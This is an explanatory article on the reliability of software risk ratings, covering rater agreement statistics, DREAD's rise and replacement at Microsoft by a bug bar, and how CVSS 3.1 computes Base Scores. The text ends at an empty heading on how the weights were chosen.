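# Reliability of risk ratings in threat models: DREAD, CVSS and AI capability thresholds

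## What a risk rating is and how its reliability can be tested

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong with a system, who could cause it and how. The engineers and security staff who write one may list dozens of threats to a single product, from a stolen password to a forged software update. They usually rate each threat with a word such as "High" or a number, and deal with the highest first. Microsoft's staff did this in the early 2000s with a scheme called DREAD. Much of the security industry now rates software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a handful of multiple-choice judgments into a Base Score from 0 to 10. AI developers make a related judgment when they decide whether a new model's dangerous capabilities are advanced enough to require stronger safeguards.

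A rating of this kind is useful only if different people would give the same threat a similar rating, and if the high ratings go to the threats that end up doing harm. Researchers can test both properties, and have done so for software flaws for well over a decade.

Teams rate threats because they find more than they can fix. Companies seldom publish their threat models, so the best public figures on this mismatch concern flaws in finished software. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported that submissions to the public catalogue of such flaws rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts worked through nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 15, 2026, they have given priority to flaws that meet certain criteria and left the rest in a "lowest priority" group with no date for analysis. *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026),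 by the security company Trend Micro, put the total for 2025 at 48,185 and cited a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for 2026. By mid-November, the 2026 count had passed 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). Each organisation has to deal only with flaws in the products it runs, but a large one may still face thousands.

### How the public record of software flaws works

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets an attacker do something the system's owner has not permitted. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it. When a vulnerability becomes public, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) record with an identifier, such as CVE-2025-68613, so that people know they are discussing the same flaw. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue these records. A CNA is often the vendor of the affected software, but can also be an open-source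 project or a research group. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) lists every CVE and has long been where people look up severity scores.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in a real attack, and there is a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. Failed attacks count, including those on decoy machines, but scanning for the flaw or publishing a proof of concept (code that shows how an attack would work) does not. CISA added 324 flaws between the start of 2026 and November 27, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026).

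Researchers often treat a KEV entry as the sign that a flaw has led to harm. This is convenient because every entry carries a date, but the catalogue is incomplete. It omits flaws that attackers use without anyone noticing and flaws that have no remedy.

### Severity, likelihood and risk

Severity is how bad the consequences are if an attacker exploits a flaw. Likelihood is the chance that an attacker exploits it within some period. Risk combines the two, most simply by multiplying them. A flaw that would cost a company $1 million, with a 1% chance of an attack this year, carries an expected loss of $10,000. A flaw that would cost $20,000, with a 50% chance of an attack this year, carries the same expected loss.

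CVE-2026-55200, for example, is a flaw in libssh2, a library that programs use to make encrypted connections to other machines. A remote attacker who sends a packet with an excessively large value in its length field can corrupt the program's memory and run their own code. The security training institute SANS listed the flaw with a score of 9.2. Readers can see from the description why the severity is high, but they learn much less from it about likelihood, which depends on how many machines within reach run the affected version and on whether attackers have easier ways in. The SANS entry lacked the KEV mark that other entries in the list carried, but because the KEV catalog is so incomplete, this is only weak evidence that attackers had not exploited the flaw.

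The evidence is firmer for severe flaws as a group. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) examined CVEs published in the first three months of 2026, starting 30 days after each was published and excluding those already in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). Of the 1,434 flaws that scored exactly 9.8, CISA added four (0.28%) to the catalog over the following 180 days. The rate across all 15,141 flaws in the sample was 0.07%. A flaw rated 9.8 was therefore still very unlikely to be added, but nearly four times as likely as the average flaw, although four cases are too few to estimate that ratio precisely.

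Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* that FIRST, the association of security teams that maintains CVSS, says it measures severity and should not be used to measure risk. They also cite earlier work which found that companies often use it that way anyway. US policy has recently moved away from the practice. In June, CISA (2026) directed federal agencies to prioritize patches by severity, meaning how much damage a successful attack would do, and by three other factors: whether the affected machine is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog and whether attackers can automate the exploit.

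### Agreement, repeatability and predictive validity

Agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same case the same rating. A researcher can measure it in an afternoon by having several people rate the same descriptions independently and comparing their ratings.

Repeatability is how consistently a rater gives the same case the same rating at different times. It takes longer to test because raters need time to forget their earlier answers. Wunder and colleagues asked 59 CVSS users to rescore flaws they had scored nine months earlier, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings. This is a share of users, so the share of individual ratings that changed may well be lower.

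Predictive validity is how well ratings pick out the cases that later lead to harm. To test it, a study needs ratings made before the harm was known. A rater who already knows that criminals are using a flaw may score it higher for that reason, which would make the ratings look more predictive than they are. Martinuz and Ceravolo avoided this by using archived records to reconstruct each flaw's score on a fixed day, and by counting only the KEV entries that came afterwards.

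Raters who agree with one another do not necessarily predict well. Suppose ten analysts follow a rule that any flaw an attacker can reach over the network is "High" and everything else is "Low". They will agree almost perfectly, and each will give the same ratings a year later. But if the attackers who target their company mostly send malicious documents by email, all ten will have rated the wrong flaws "High". Raters who learned from the same handbook, or who read the same vendor's description of a flaw, can share a mistake in this way, and adding another rater with the same training would not expose it.

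Poor agreement, on the other hand, does put a limit on prediction. Think of each rating as a true value plus a random error that has nothing to do with whether harm follows. The reliability of the ratings is then the share of their variation that comes from real differences between cases, the rest being noise. A standard result in statistics, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, is that

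observed correlation with harm = true correlation with harm × √reliability.

If the true values would correlate with harm at 0.6, and half the variation in the ratings is noise, the ratings will correlate with harm at only 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.42. A better formula for combining the judgments cannot remove this limit if the judgments are noisy. Averaging several raters helps, provided that their errors are independent. The limit applies to ratings from whichever rater happens to be on duty. One unusually good analyst in a group that disagrees can still predict well, but this is useful only if that analyst can be identified.

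### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree is the most obvious measure of agreement, but it can be very misleading when one answer is common. Bland's *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives the example of an observer who answers "No" in 80 cases out of 100 and a colleague who answers "No" every time. They agree on 80% of the cases, even though the colleague could have answered without looking at any of them.

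Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters label each of 100 threats "High" or "not High". Each rater labels 70 threats "High", and they give the same label to 80 threats.

| | Rater B: High | Rater B: not High | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: High | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Rater A: not High | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

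If the two had assigned their labels at random, while still calling 70% of threats High, both would have said "High" in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both "not High" in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Two scales that Bland reproduces both label values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", but he treats them only as a guide because how much agreement is enough depends on what the ratings are for. The precision of kappa also depends on the sample size. With 100 threats, Bland's formula for the standard error gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.34 to 0.71 for this example, which covers values from "fair" to "good" on one of the scales.

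Statisticians use the same calculation to measure repeatability, comparing one person's earlier and later answers instead of two raters' answers. Joseph Fleiss published a version for more than two raters in 1971. There is also a weighted version for ordered levels, where confusing "Low" with "Critical" should count for more than confusing "High" with "Critical".

Kappa falls when one category is rare, even if the raters are just as good, and this matters when rating rare dangers. Bland gives a formula for the simple case where every rater has the same probability of being right, whatever the true answer is. If raters are right 90% of the time, kappa is 0.64 when half of the threats are truly High, but 0.25 when only 5% are. A low kappa is therefore not good evidence of careless rating if nearly every case in the study belonged in one category, and it is risky to compare kappas between studies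 with very different mixes of cases.

### Why cut-offs magnify noise

Organisations often set a cut-off score that triggers an action, so a small error in a score can do more damage than it would if people used scores only as a rough guide. In CVSS, for example, the "High" band starts at 7.0, and a company might require staff to fix every vulnerability rated 7.0 or higher within a month.

Suppose a flaw has a true score of 7.3, meaning the average that a very large number of competent raters would give it. Individual ratings scatter around that average in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The cut-off lies 0.3 below the true score, or 0.6 standard deviations, and about 27% of ratings will land on the wrong side of it. Two raters working separately will disagree about whether the flaw needs the urgent fix about 40% of the time, although their scores typically differ by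 around half a point. The effect fades quickly with distance from the cut-off:

| True score | Ratings that fall below 7.0 | Pairs of raters who land on opposite sides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7.0 | 50% | 50% |
| 7.3 | 27% | 40% |
| 7.6 | 12% | 20% |
| 8.0 | 2% | 4% |

How much trouble a cut-off causes therefore depends on both how noisy the raters are and how many cases lie close to it. Averaging four independent ratings would halve the standard deviation and reduce the 27% to about 12%, but it would not reduce an error that all four raters share.

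CVE-2025-68613, published in December 2025, is an example of a flaw crossing a cut-off. Martinuz and Ceravolo simulated an organisation with time to examine only the top 5% of flaws by score. Seven days after publication, the flaw had a score of 9.9 from a provider other than the NVD, which put it on the list. By day 30 the NVD had rated it 8.8. The simulation gave precedence to NVD ratings, so the flaw fell below the list's cut-off of 9.8 and was dropped. CISA listed it as exploited on March 11, 2026.

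Cut-offs can determine how flaws are disclosed as well as the order of repairs. Under curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, people who find a flaw in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, should report it publicly if its severity is Low or Medium. High and Critical flaws stay private until a release with a fix is ready. A finder who rates a High flaw as Medium may therefore reveal it to attackers before users can protect themselves. Anyone unsure of the severity can start with a private report.

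### Precision and recall

When a team uses ratings to list the flaws it should fix, precision and recall measure how good the list is. Precision is the share of flaws on the list that turn out to matter. Recall is the share of all the flaws that matter which the list includes. A team can raise recall by lengthening the list, but precision will usually fall, and staff will spend more time on flaws that nobody was going to attack.

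Martinuz and Ceravolo's sample for 2025 contained 38,368 flaws, of which 40 entered the KEV catalog during the 180-day observation period. A list of the 1,919 flaws with the highest CVSS scores included five of those 40, so its recall was 12.5% (5/40) and its precision was 0.26% (5/1,919). A random list of the same length would have included two of the 40 on average, so the scores did better than chance. A perfect list of that length would have had a precision of only 2.1%, because there were 40 flaws to find.

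Rating errors also produce a higher proportion of false alarms when harmful threats are rare. If 100 of 10,000 threats will lead to harm, and a rater judges each one correctly 90% of the time, the rater will flag 90 of the 100 harmful threats, a recall of 90%. The rater will also flag 10% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is another 990. About one in twelve of the 1,080 flagged threats will lead to harm.

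## DREAD at Microsoft, 2002 to 2008

In February and March 2002, Microsoft taught its developers, testers and designers about security during the Windows Security Push. *Threat Modeling*, a CODE Magazine article by Michael Howard, whose team did the teaching, describes the method designers learned. A group of up to ten people drew a diagram of the program and listed the threats to each part. They scored each threat from 1 to 10 for the damage it could do and again for its likelihood, then multiplied the two scores to get the risk. Howard thought the formula mattered little as long as teams were "realistic and consistent".

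Consistency proved difficult. Meier, Mackman and colleagues (2003), in *Threat Modeling*, a chapter of Microsoft's guidance on web applications, started from the same multiplication but warned that with so simple a system "team members usually will not agree on ratings". They offered DREAD as the remedy. It replaces the two broad judgments with five narrower ones:

- Damage potential: how much harm a successful attack would do.
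- Reproducibility: how reliably the attack works when someone repeats it.
- Exploitability: how little skill and effort the attack takes.
- Affected users: what share of users the attack would hit.
- Discoverability: how easily someone could find the flaw.

According to the security company Cyral, Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc had published DREAD in 2002, in the second edition of their book *Writing Secure Code*. The book, as quoted in Udell's *Threat modeling* (2004), credits DREAD to Howard and three others at Microsoft, Loren Kohnfelder, Praerit Garg and Jason Garms. It credits the same four with STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Teams used STRIDE to find threats and DREAD to rank them.

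### The two scales

In the original version, the person reporting a flaw scored each factor from 1 to 10 and took the average. Meier and colleagues preferred a smaller scale because they thought a large one made consistent rating harder. Their version has three levels, each with a description, here in shortened form:

| Factor | High (3) | Medium (2) | Low (1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage potential | Attacker gains an administrator's powers | Sensitive information leaks | Trivial information leaks |
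| Reproducibility | Works every time | Works only at certain moments | Very hard to repeat, even for someone who knows the flaw |
| Exploitability | A novice programmer could do it quickly | A skilled programmer could do it | Takes extreme skill and deep knowledge every time |
| Affected users | All users, or key customers | Some users, or an unusual configuration | Very few users, or an obscure feature |
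| Discoverability | Published information explains the attack | The flaw is in a seldom-used part of the product | The flaw is obscure |

The rater adds up the five numbers. A total of 12 to 15 is High, 8 to 11 is Medium and 5 to 7 is Low. Meier and colleagues scored an attacker reading passwords off the network as 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, a total of 12. They scored SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a program's input, as 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2, a total of 14. Both threats are High, but another rater who scored the password threat one point lower on any factor would have called it Medium.

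The guidance's text also contradicted its table. The text suggested 1 for High and 3 for Low, but the table used 3 for High and 1 for Low. A team that used the text's numbers but kept the bands for the totals would have scored the password threat 8 (Medium) and SQL injection 6 (Low).

Splitting one judgment into five can reduce noise in the same way as averaging several raters, if the errors are independent. But a rater who thinks a flaw is serious may score it high in all five categories, which would make the errors correlated.

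### Two scores for one flaw

*Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010* (Sullivan, 2010) gives an example in which the errors are correlated. Sullivan worked on the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the security practices that Microsoft requires of its product teams. In his example, a developer called Doug and a tester called Tina rate the same SQL injection flaw in a web application's administration page.

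| Factor | Doug | Tina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage potential | 5 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 10 |
| Exploitability | 2 | 10 |
| Affected users | 1 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 3.8 | 10.0 |

Doug and Tina's scores differ partly because Tina knows more about the attack. Doug thinks it takes an expert a long time, while Tina knows that free tools automate it. The wording of the factors also leaves room for different readings. Doug scores affected users at 1 because few people use the page, while Tina scores it at 10 because those people are administrators. On damage, they give the same reason, that an attacker could read and alter the database, but their scores still differ by five points. Sullivan adds that the team would certainly have fixed the flaw before release if Tina had found it first, and might well have postponed the fix if Doug had.

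Doug and Tina are fictional, so the example shows how raters could disagree but not how often they did. General web searches turn up no controlled test in which several people independently rated the same threats with DREAD, although the research literature may contain one. The case against DREAD rests on the testimony of people who worked with it. They saw many real ratings but published no counts, and some of them were responsible for the methods that replaced it.

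### Shostack's objections

Adam Shostack led threat modeling for the SDL. By 2008, when he published *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, the company's method had four steps: draw the system, list the threats, decide what to do about each one and check the work. None of the steps used DREAD. Shostack allowed that DREAD might suit some systems, but wrote that for software it seemed to "add numbers without defining their scales", which could make a judgment look like a calculation. He gives fuller reasons in *The DREAD Pirates*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog.

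His main complaint is that nothing distinguishes a 6 from a 7. Two people can agree about a flaw and still rate it differently, particularly in the middle of the scale. Experts who rate flaws together for years may settle on a common standard, but Microsoft had moved threat modeling from experts to ordinary product teams. Shostack wrote in 2007 that this change had exposed problems in the older processes. In 2008 he guessed that most people doing the work had received at most two hours of training in recent years.

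Small differences of this kind matter because teams set a cut-off. Suppose a team fixes everything above 6.5, and two raters score the same flaw:

- Rater A: 6, 6, 7, 6, 7. The total is 32 and the average 6.4, so the flaw can wait.
- Rater B: 7, 7, 7, 6, 7. The total is 34 and the average 6.8, so the team must fix it.

The ratings agree on three factors and differ by one point on the other two. Noise can move a score across any cut-off it is near, but Shostack also objects that the 6.5 cut-off is arbitrary because it is unrelated to what Microsoft would have to fix if an outsider reported the flaw.

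A cut-off also gives people a reason to argue scores down. *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever* (Shostack, 2019), a mailing-list message, describes a team that treats 8 and above as critical. Someone notices that a flaw would fall just below 8 if its discoverability were a 6 instead of a 7, and asks for the change. Shostack writes that "it's hard to say no" without a definition of either number. Lowering one factor by one point lowers the average by 0.2, enough to take a flaw from 8.0 to 7.8. Because bargaining always pushes scores down, averaging scores from more raters on the same team would not cancel out its effect.

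Counting affected users causes a different problem. Shostack asks whether a flaw that lets a remote attacker run code matters less in Flight Simulator than in Word. If a rater gave affected users a 2 for the game and a 10 for the word processor, and scored the other four factors the same, the averages would differ by 1.6. That difference makes sense for someone dividing Microsoft's whole security budget. But the Flight Simulator team has no flaws in Word to fix, and its customers would lose control of their computers just as completely as Word's would.

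Shostack's complaint that DREAD leaves out the cost of a fix is more debatable. Office macros, small programs inside documents, might score 10, but customers rely on them, so the team would raise the matter with management and then leave them in place. Wrong permissions on a cloud storage folder take minutes to correct, so there is little point in discussing how discoverable they are. Sullivan, by contrast, argues that a team deciding whether to fix a security flaw should ignore how much retesting the fix needs and how close the release date is, because attackers do not care about either. The two positions are compatible if the rating measures only the danger and the team weighs the cost separately. Shostack's objection then applies to the rule that everything above 6.5 gets fixed, and he accepts that other rating systems leave out cost too.

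Finally, DREAD conflicted with the way Microsoft handled flaws that outsiders reported. A flaw could have a DREAD score of 5.5, below the threshold, and still need a critical update once it was public. According to the Shostack + Friends Blog post, repeated conflicts between the two systems led Microsoft to replace DREAD. These conflicts are the closest thing to evidence on whether DREAD scores identified the flaws that mattered, but Shostack does not say how many there were.

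### The dispute over discoverability

Many of these clashes came from the fifth factor, discoverability. A flaw that nobody outside the company knows about may deserve a 1 on Monday, then a 10 on Tuesday if someone describes it on a public mailing list overnight. The change adds nine points to the total and 1.8 to the average. A flaw with scores of 8, 7, 6, 6 and 1 would go from 5.6 to 7.4 without any change in the software. With a bar at 6.5, the same change would push any flaw with an average between 4.8 and 6.4 over the bar.

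A measure of risk can reasonably rise when a flaw is disclosed, because disclosure makes an attack more likely. But a team has to decide before release, and customers may run the product for years afterwards. A low discoverability score is therefore a forecast that nobody will find the flaw in that time. Shostack thinks people tend to underestimate how easily others will find the flaws in their own product.

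One solution is to give every flaw the maximum discoverability score of 10. Cyral reports that *Writing Secure Code* always did so. If so, Shostack's objection applies more to the way people used DREAD than to its original design. Sullivan, however, describes Microsoft's staff scoring all five factors from 1 to 10. Another solution is to drop discoverability. Both solutions put threats in the same order, since adding 10 to every total cannot change the ranking. They differ only in where the cut-off falls. With discoverability fixed at 10, a cut-off of 6.5 corresponds to an average of about 5.6 on the other four factors. Either solution would help Doug and Tina a little. With discoverability fixed at 10, Doug's average rises to 5.6, still 4.4 points below Tina's.

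### LeBlanc's defence

LeBlanc, by then working on Office, defended DREAD as an aid to discussion. In the August 2007 Microsoft blog post *dread and the phb*, he wrote that risk depends on the vulnerability, whether anyone is actively trying to exploit it, and the value at stake. He added that the risk of making a fix counts against making it. He considered DREAD "a reasonable start" on the vulnerability but no guide to the other two factors. He "wouldn't try to put a score on it", and suggested explaining the problem to managers in a paragraph.

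eSecurity Planet's *Which Threat Risk Model Is Right for Your Organization?* (2016) reports that he also argued that the five factors are a good set because none of them implies another. This is doubtful in practice, because a rater can easily count one fact twice. In the table by Meier and colleagues, published instructions for an attack raise discoverability to High, and the same instructions may well let a novice carry it out, which raises exploitability too.

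LeBlanc, a co-author of the book that introduced DREAD, conceded most of what the critics said about the numbers. He said that he didn't know the difference between a discoverability of 6 and one of 7 either. He also pointed out an "obvious malfunction" in the averaging. A flaw that scores 1 for damage and 10 for everything else, such as a pop-up advertisement, averages 8.2. So does a flaw that scores 1 for discoverability and 10 for everything else, which in his example causes the heat death of the universe. The three-level scale has the same problem, since both flaws would total 13 and be rated High.

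### The bug bar

Microsoft replaced DREAD with a "bug bar", a table that fixes in advance the severity of each kind of flaw. Whoever files the flaw chooses its STRIDE category, says whether it affects a server or a user's own machine (the "client"), and finds the description that fits. The table then gives the severity. Microsoft publishes the one it uses for Windows, which contains entries such as these:

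| What the flaw allows | Where | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A remote attacker without an account can run their own code | Server | Critical |
| A remote user with an account can run their own code | Server | Important |
| One malicious network packet crashes the system | Server | Important |
| The browser's address bar shows a false address in ordinary use | Client | Important |
| Opening a Word document crashes the machine | Client | Moderate |
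| Opening a JPEG image crashes the photo viewer | Client | Low |

Doug and Tina would have less to argue about with the Windows table, which rates SQL injection as Critical if an attacker without an account can use it to run code. If a logged-in user can alter a database with it, the flaw is Important in "a common or default scenario" and Moderate in "a specific scenario". They might still disagree about which rating applies. But Sullivan reports that Microsoft's teams had to fix every security flaw above Low before release, however close the date, so a team would have had to fix the flaw under any of the three ratings.

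The bug bar removes several of DREAD's faults. It doesn't average scores, so a high score on one factor cannot make up for a low one on another. It drops discoverability, and publicity does not change the rating. Microsoft's security response team uses the same table for flaws that outsiders report, so there are no longer two conflicting systems. Sullivan also shows how to make bargaining harder by having the bug-tracking software work out the severity from the chosen description and letting staff raise it but not lower it. A determined developer could still choose a milder description.

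Much of the judgment now lies in interpreting the bug bar's wording. To rate a flaw that knocks out a server, staff must decide whether it is "easy to exploit" and sometimes whether the server is a "high value asset". Microsoft defines some of its terms at length. Clicking a link in an email does not count as "extensive user interaction", but typing in a web address does. The Windows table also notes that such interaction does not automatically lower the severity by one level, which suggests that some people had read it that way. The bug bar still has a cut-off, between Low and Moderate. It still leaves out the cost of a fix, and it also omits most of the likelihood factors that DREAD tried to cover.

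A bug bar with loose descriptions would bring back the difficulty of choosing between a 6 and a 7. Microsoft's training material, *Prioritize security issues*, tells organisations to follow their own bug bar and gives a short sample that defines a Critical flaw as one that "may cause critical impact". The sample adds examples, but two raters could easily disagree about a case the examples do not cover. Sullivan calls the bug bar "more consistent" than DREAD, and the detail in the Windows table makes that plausible, but he gives no figures for agreement between raters under either system.

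### DREAD outside Microsoft

OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, tried to repair DREAD with better definitions. Its contributors began discussing ways to score vulnerabilities in June 2014, with a message by Chivers (2014), *OpenStack Security Vulnerability Impact Metrics*. The draft that followed, OpenStack's *Security/OSSA-Metrics*, described several points on each ten-point scale and fixed discoverability at 10. It then tried the scheme on three real flaws that already had an importance rating:

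| Effect of the flaw | Importance already assigned | DREAD average | Label in the draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A user can read passwords in a configuration file | Medium | 7.4 | Important |
| A user can make the network service hang | Medium | 7.0 | Critical |
| A user can fill a machine's disk | Critical | 6.8 | Important |

The flaw that OpenStack had considered the most important came last, and a flaw that scored 7.0 received a more serious label than one that scored 7.4. The definitions did not prevent odd scores either. On the scale for affected users, 5 meant the users of one project and 10 meant everyone, but a flaw affecting "All Nova API users" scored 4, while one affecting only the users on a single machine scored 6. Three cases are too few to establish how well DREAD works, and the earlier ratings may have been wrong. The draft is still labeled "Work in progress". OpenStack's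 current *Vulnerability Management Process* does not mention DREAD, and classifies reports by whether they describe a real vulnerability and which releases can receive a fix.

Others continued to recommend DREAD. Craig Smith, who wrote *The Car Hacker's Handbook*, told eSecurity Planet in 2016 that he would rather teams finish a simple threat model than abandon a complex one. He advised them to show all five scores in their reports, which would at least show that Doug and Tina disagreed about exploitability and not just about the total. A University of Wisconsin course chapter, *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026), still teaches DREAD and reports that companies and government organisations use it, without naming any. Its scales run from 0 to 10, with descriptions for some of the numbers. On the damage scale, a leak of users' non-sensitive data fits both 5, which means that information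 has leaked, and 8, which means that an attacker has compromised "non-sensitive user data".

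## How CVSS turns judgments into a number, 2005 to 2023

CVSS was meant to give everyone who handles software flaws a common scale, whereas Microsoft had designed DREAD for its own product teams. In 2003 the National Infrastructure Advisory Council (NIAC), which advises the US president on protecting essential systems, commissioned a working group to design the scale. NIAC (2004) complained that existing rating systems tended to consider only computers connected to the internet, and proposed an "open and universal" replacement. Staff from Cisco, Symantec, Microsoft and other companies took part, as did Art Manion, who later became a prominent critic of CVSS. Manion was from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates responses to vulnerabilities.

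FIRST took over CVSS in 2005 and released version 1.0 that year. In *Improving the Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, Mell and Scarfone (2007) scored a large set of vulnerabilities with version 1.0 and found it useful but deficient as a measure of impact. Version 2 followed in June 2007 after a long series of drafts, and FIRST's *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* reproduces equations numbered 2.0 to 2.9. Version 3.0 came out in 2015. Version 3.1 followed in 2019 with the same Base Score equation, and version 4.0 came out in November 2023.

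A new version of CVSS can change a flaw's score substantially. Manion (2017), in *Desperately Seeking Severity*, gives the example of Heartbleed, which let attackers read fragments of a web server's memory, including its encryption keys. It scored 5.0 in version 2 and 7.5 in version 3. Raters using version 2 treated the leak as a partial loss of confidentiality. Under version 3, the theft of even a little information counts as a High loss of confidentiality if the consequences are direct and serious.

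CVSS avoids several features that Shostack disliked in DREAD. Each question (a "metric") has two to four possible answers, each with a written definition, so raters don't have to tell a 6 from a 7. CVSS doesn't score discoverability, because FIRST tells raters to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. It doesn't score affected users either, because FIRST considers the number of customers to be outside its scope. Anyone who publishes a score must also publish the vector, the string of answers behind it, so that readers can see which judgment produced a surprising number.

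Doug and Tina would have had less to argue about under CVSS. Doug scored exploitability low because he thought the attack needed an expert, but CVSS gives Low complexity to any attack that works every time, however much the attacker needs to know. He also could not have lowered the score by arguing that few people used the page.

### The eight metrics of version 3.1

Each answer has a fixed weight, which goes into the formula:

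| Metric | What the rater decides | Answers and weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away the attack works | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
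| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage crosses a security boundary | Unchanged or Changed; selects the version of the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much information the attacker can read | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
| Integrity (I) | How much the attacker can alter | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |
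| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can block access | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

If scope changes, the weights for Low and High privileges rise to 0.68 and 0.50.

Scope, the hardest of the eight to grasp, changes when a flaw in a component under one system of access control lets an attacker harm something under another. For instance, a flaw in a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) changes scope if it lets the attacker read files on the real machine. A flaw that crashes a web server does not change scope, even though it harms the server's users, because FIRST does not treat users as components.

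The rater writes the answers as a string of abbreviations called a vector. For a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit at will, without an account or a victim's help, the vector begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N. If the attacker gains complete control of the affected component and scope does not change, it ends with S:U/C:H/I:H/A:H.

### The Base Score formula

The formula first combines the three kinds of damage into an Impact Sub-Score (ISS):

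ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

It then calculates an impact score, which depends on scope:

- Scope unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS
- Scope changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵

The other four metrics give an exploitability score:

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

If Impact is zero or less, the Base Score is 0. Otherwise it is the sum of the two scores, with a maximum of 10:

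- Scope unchanged: Base Score = Impact + Exploitability
- Scope changed: Base Score = 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability)

The result always rounds up to one decimal place. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High and 9.0 to 10.0 Critical.

Each extra kind of damage adds less to the score than the one before. When scope is unchanged, a total loss of confidentiality alone adds 3.6 points, while a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability adds only 5.9. Exploitability can add at most 3.9. The highest possible total with scope unchanged is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, so only flaws with changed scope can score 9.9 or 10.

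The term raised to the 15th power lowers the score noticeably only when the damage is close to the maximum. It subtracts about 0.6 points when all three impact metrics are High, and less than a thousandth of a point when one is High and the others are None.

### Four scores for a malicious PDF

CVE-2009-0658 is a flaw in Adobe Acrobat and Adobe Reader. When a victim opens a PDF crafted by an attacker, the file corrupts the program's memory and the attacker's code runs. Most of the CVSS vector is fairly easy to choose. The attack is reliable (AC:L), the attacker needs no account (PR:N), the victim has to open the file (UI:R), and the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability is total (C:H/I:H/A:H).

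Attack vector and scope are harder to rate. The file may arrive by email or from a website, which suggests Network, but the vulnerable program reads it on the victim's machine, which suggests Local. The attacker's code starts in Acrobat and can reach the victim's other files, which a rater might take for a change of scope.

With all three impact metrics High, ISS is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915. Impact is then 5.873 if scope is unchanged and 6.048 if it changes. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 1.835 for a local attack. Replacing 0.55 with 0.85 gives 2.835 for a network attack. The four combinations are:

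| Attack vector | Scope | Calculation | Base Score | Severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local | Unchanged | 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708 | 7.8 | High |
| Network | Unchanged | 5.873 + 2.835 = 8.708 | 8.8 | High |
| Local | Changed | 1.08 × (6.048 + 1.835) = 8.513 | 8.6 | High |
| Network | Changed | 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.835) = 9.594 | 9.6 | Critical |

FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) supports the lowest score. Raters should normally choose Local for a flaw in a program that reads documents, however the document arrives, and leave scope unchanged for a simple PDF reader that has no access controls of its own. But they should choose Network if the flaw is in a browser plugin that receives the file directly. Acrobat came with such a plugin, so the right answer depends partly on how the victim opens the file. Written definitions therefore leave some room for disagreement. Wunder and colleagues found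 that users rated certain metrics inconsistently even for common types of flaw.

Following the rules carefully can also produce an odd ranking. In one of FIRST's examples, anyone on the internet can make a web server reveal its administrator's password. In another, someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine can obtain the same kind of password. The first flaw scores 7.5 and the second 7.8. FIRST reasons that the second attacker can certainly log in with the password and take over the machine, while the first may have nowhere to enter it. The rule is defensible, but many administrators would surely fix the first flaw sooner.

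Organisations can adjust the Base Score with optional Temporal metrics, which cover things that change, such as whether exploit code exists, and Environmental metrics, which cover their own systems. If no exploit code exists (× 0.91) and Adobe has released a fix (× 0.95), the Acrobat flaw's score drops from 7.8 to 6.8 after rounding up. If the fix is out but reliable exploit code is widely available, the score is 7.5. Manion objects that leaving the exploit metric blank has the same effect as choosing its highest value. The score then does not separate the few flaws that attackers are known to use from the many that nobody has assessed.

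### How the maintainers chose the weights

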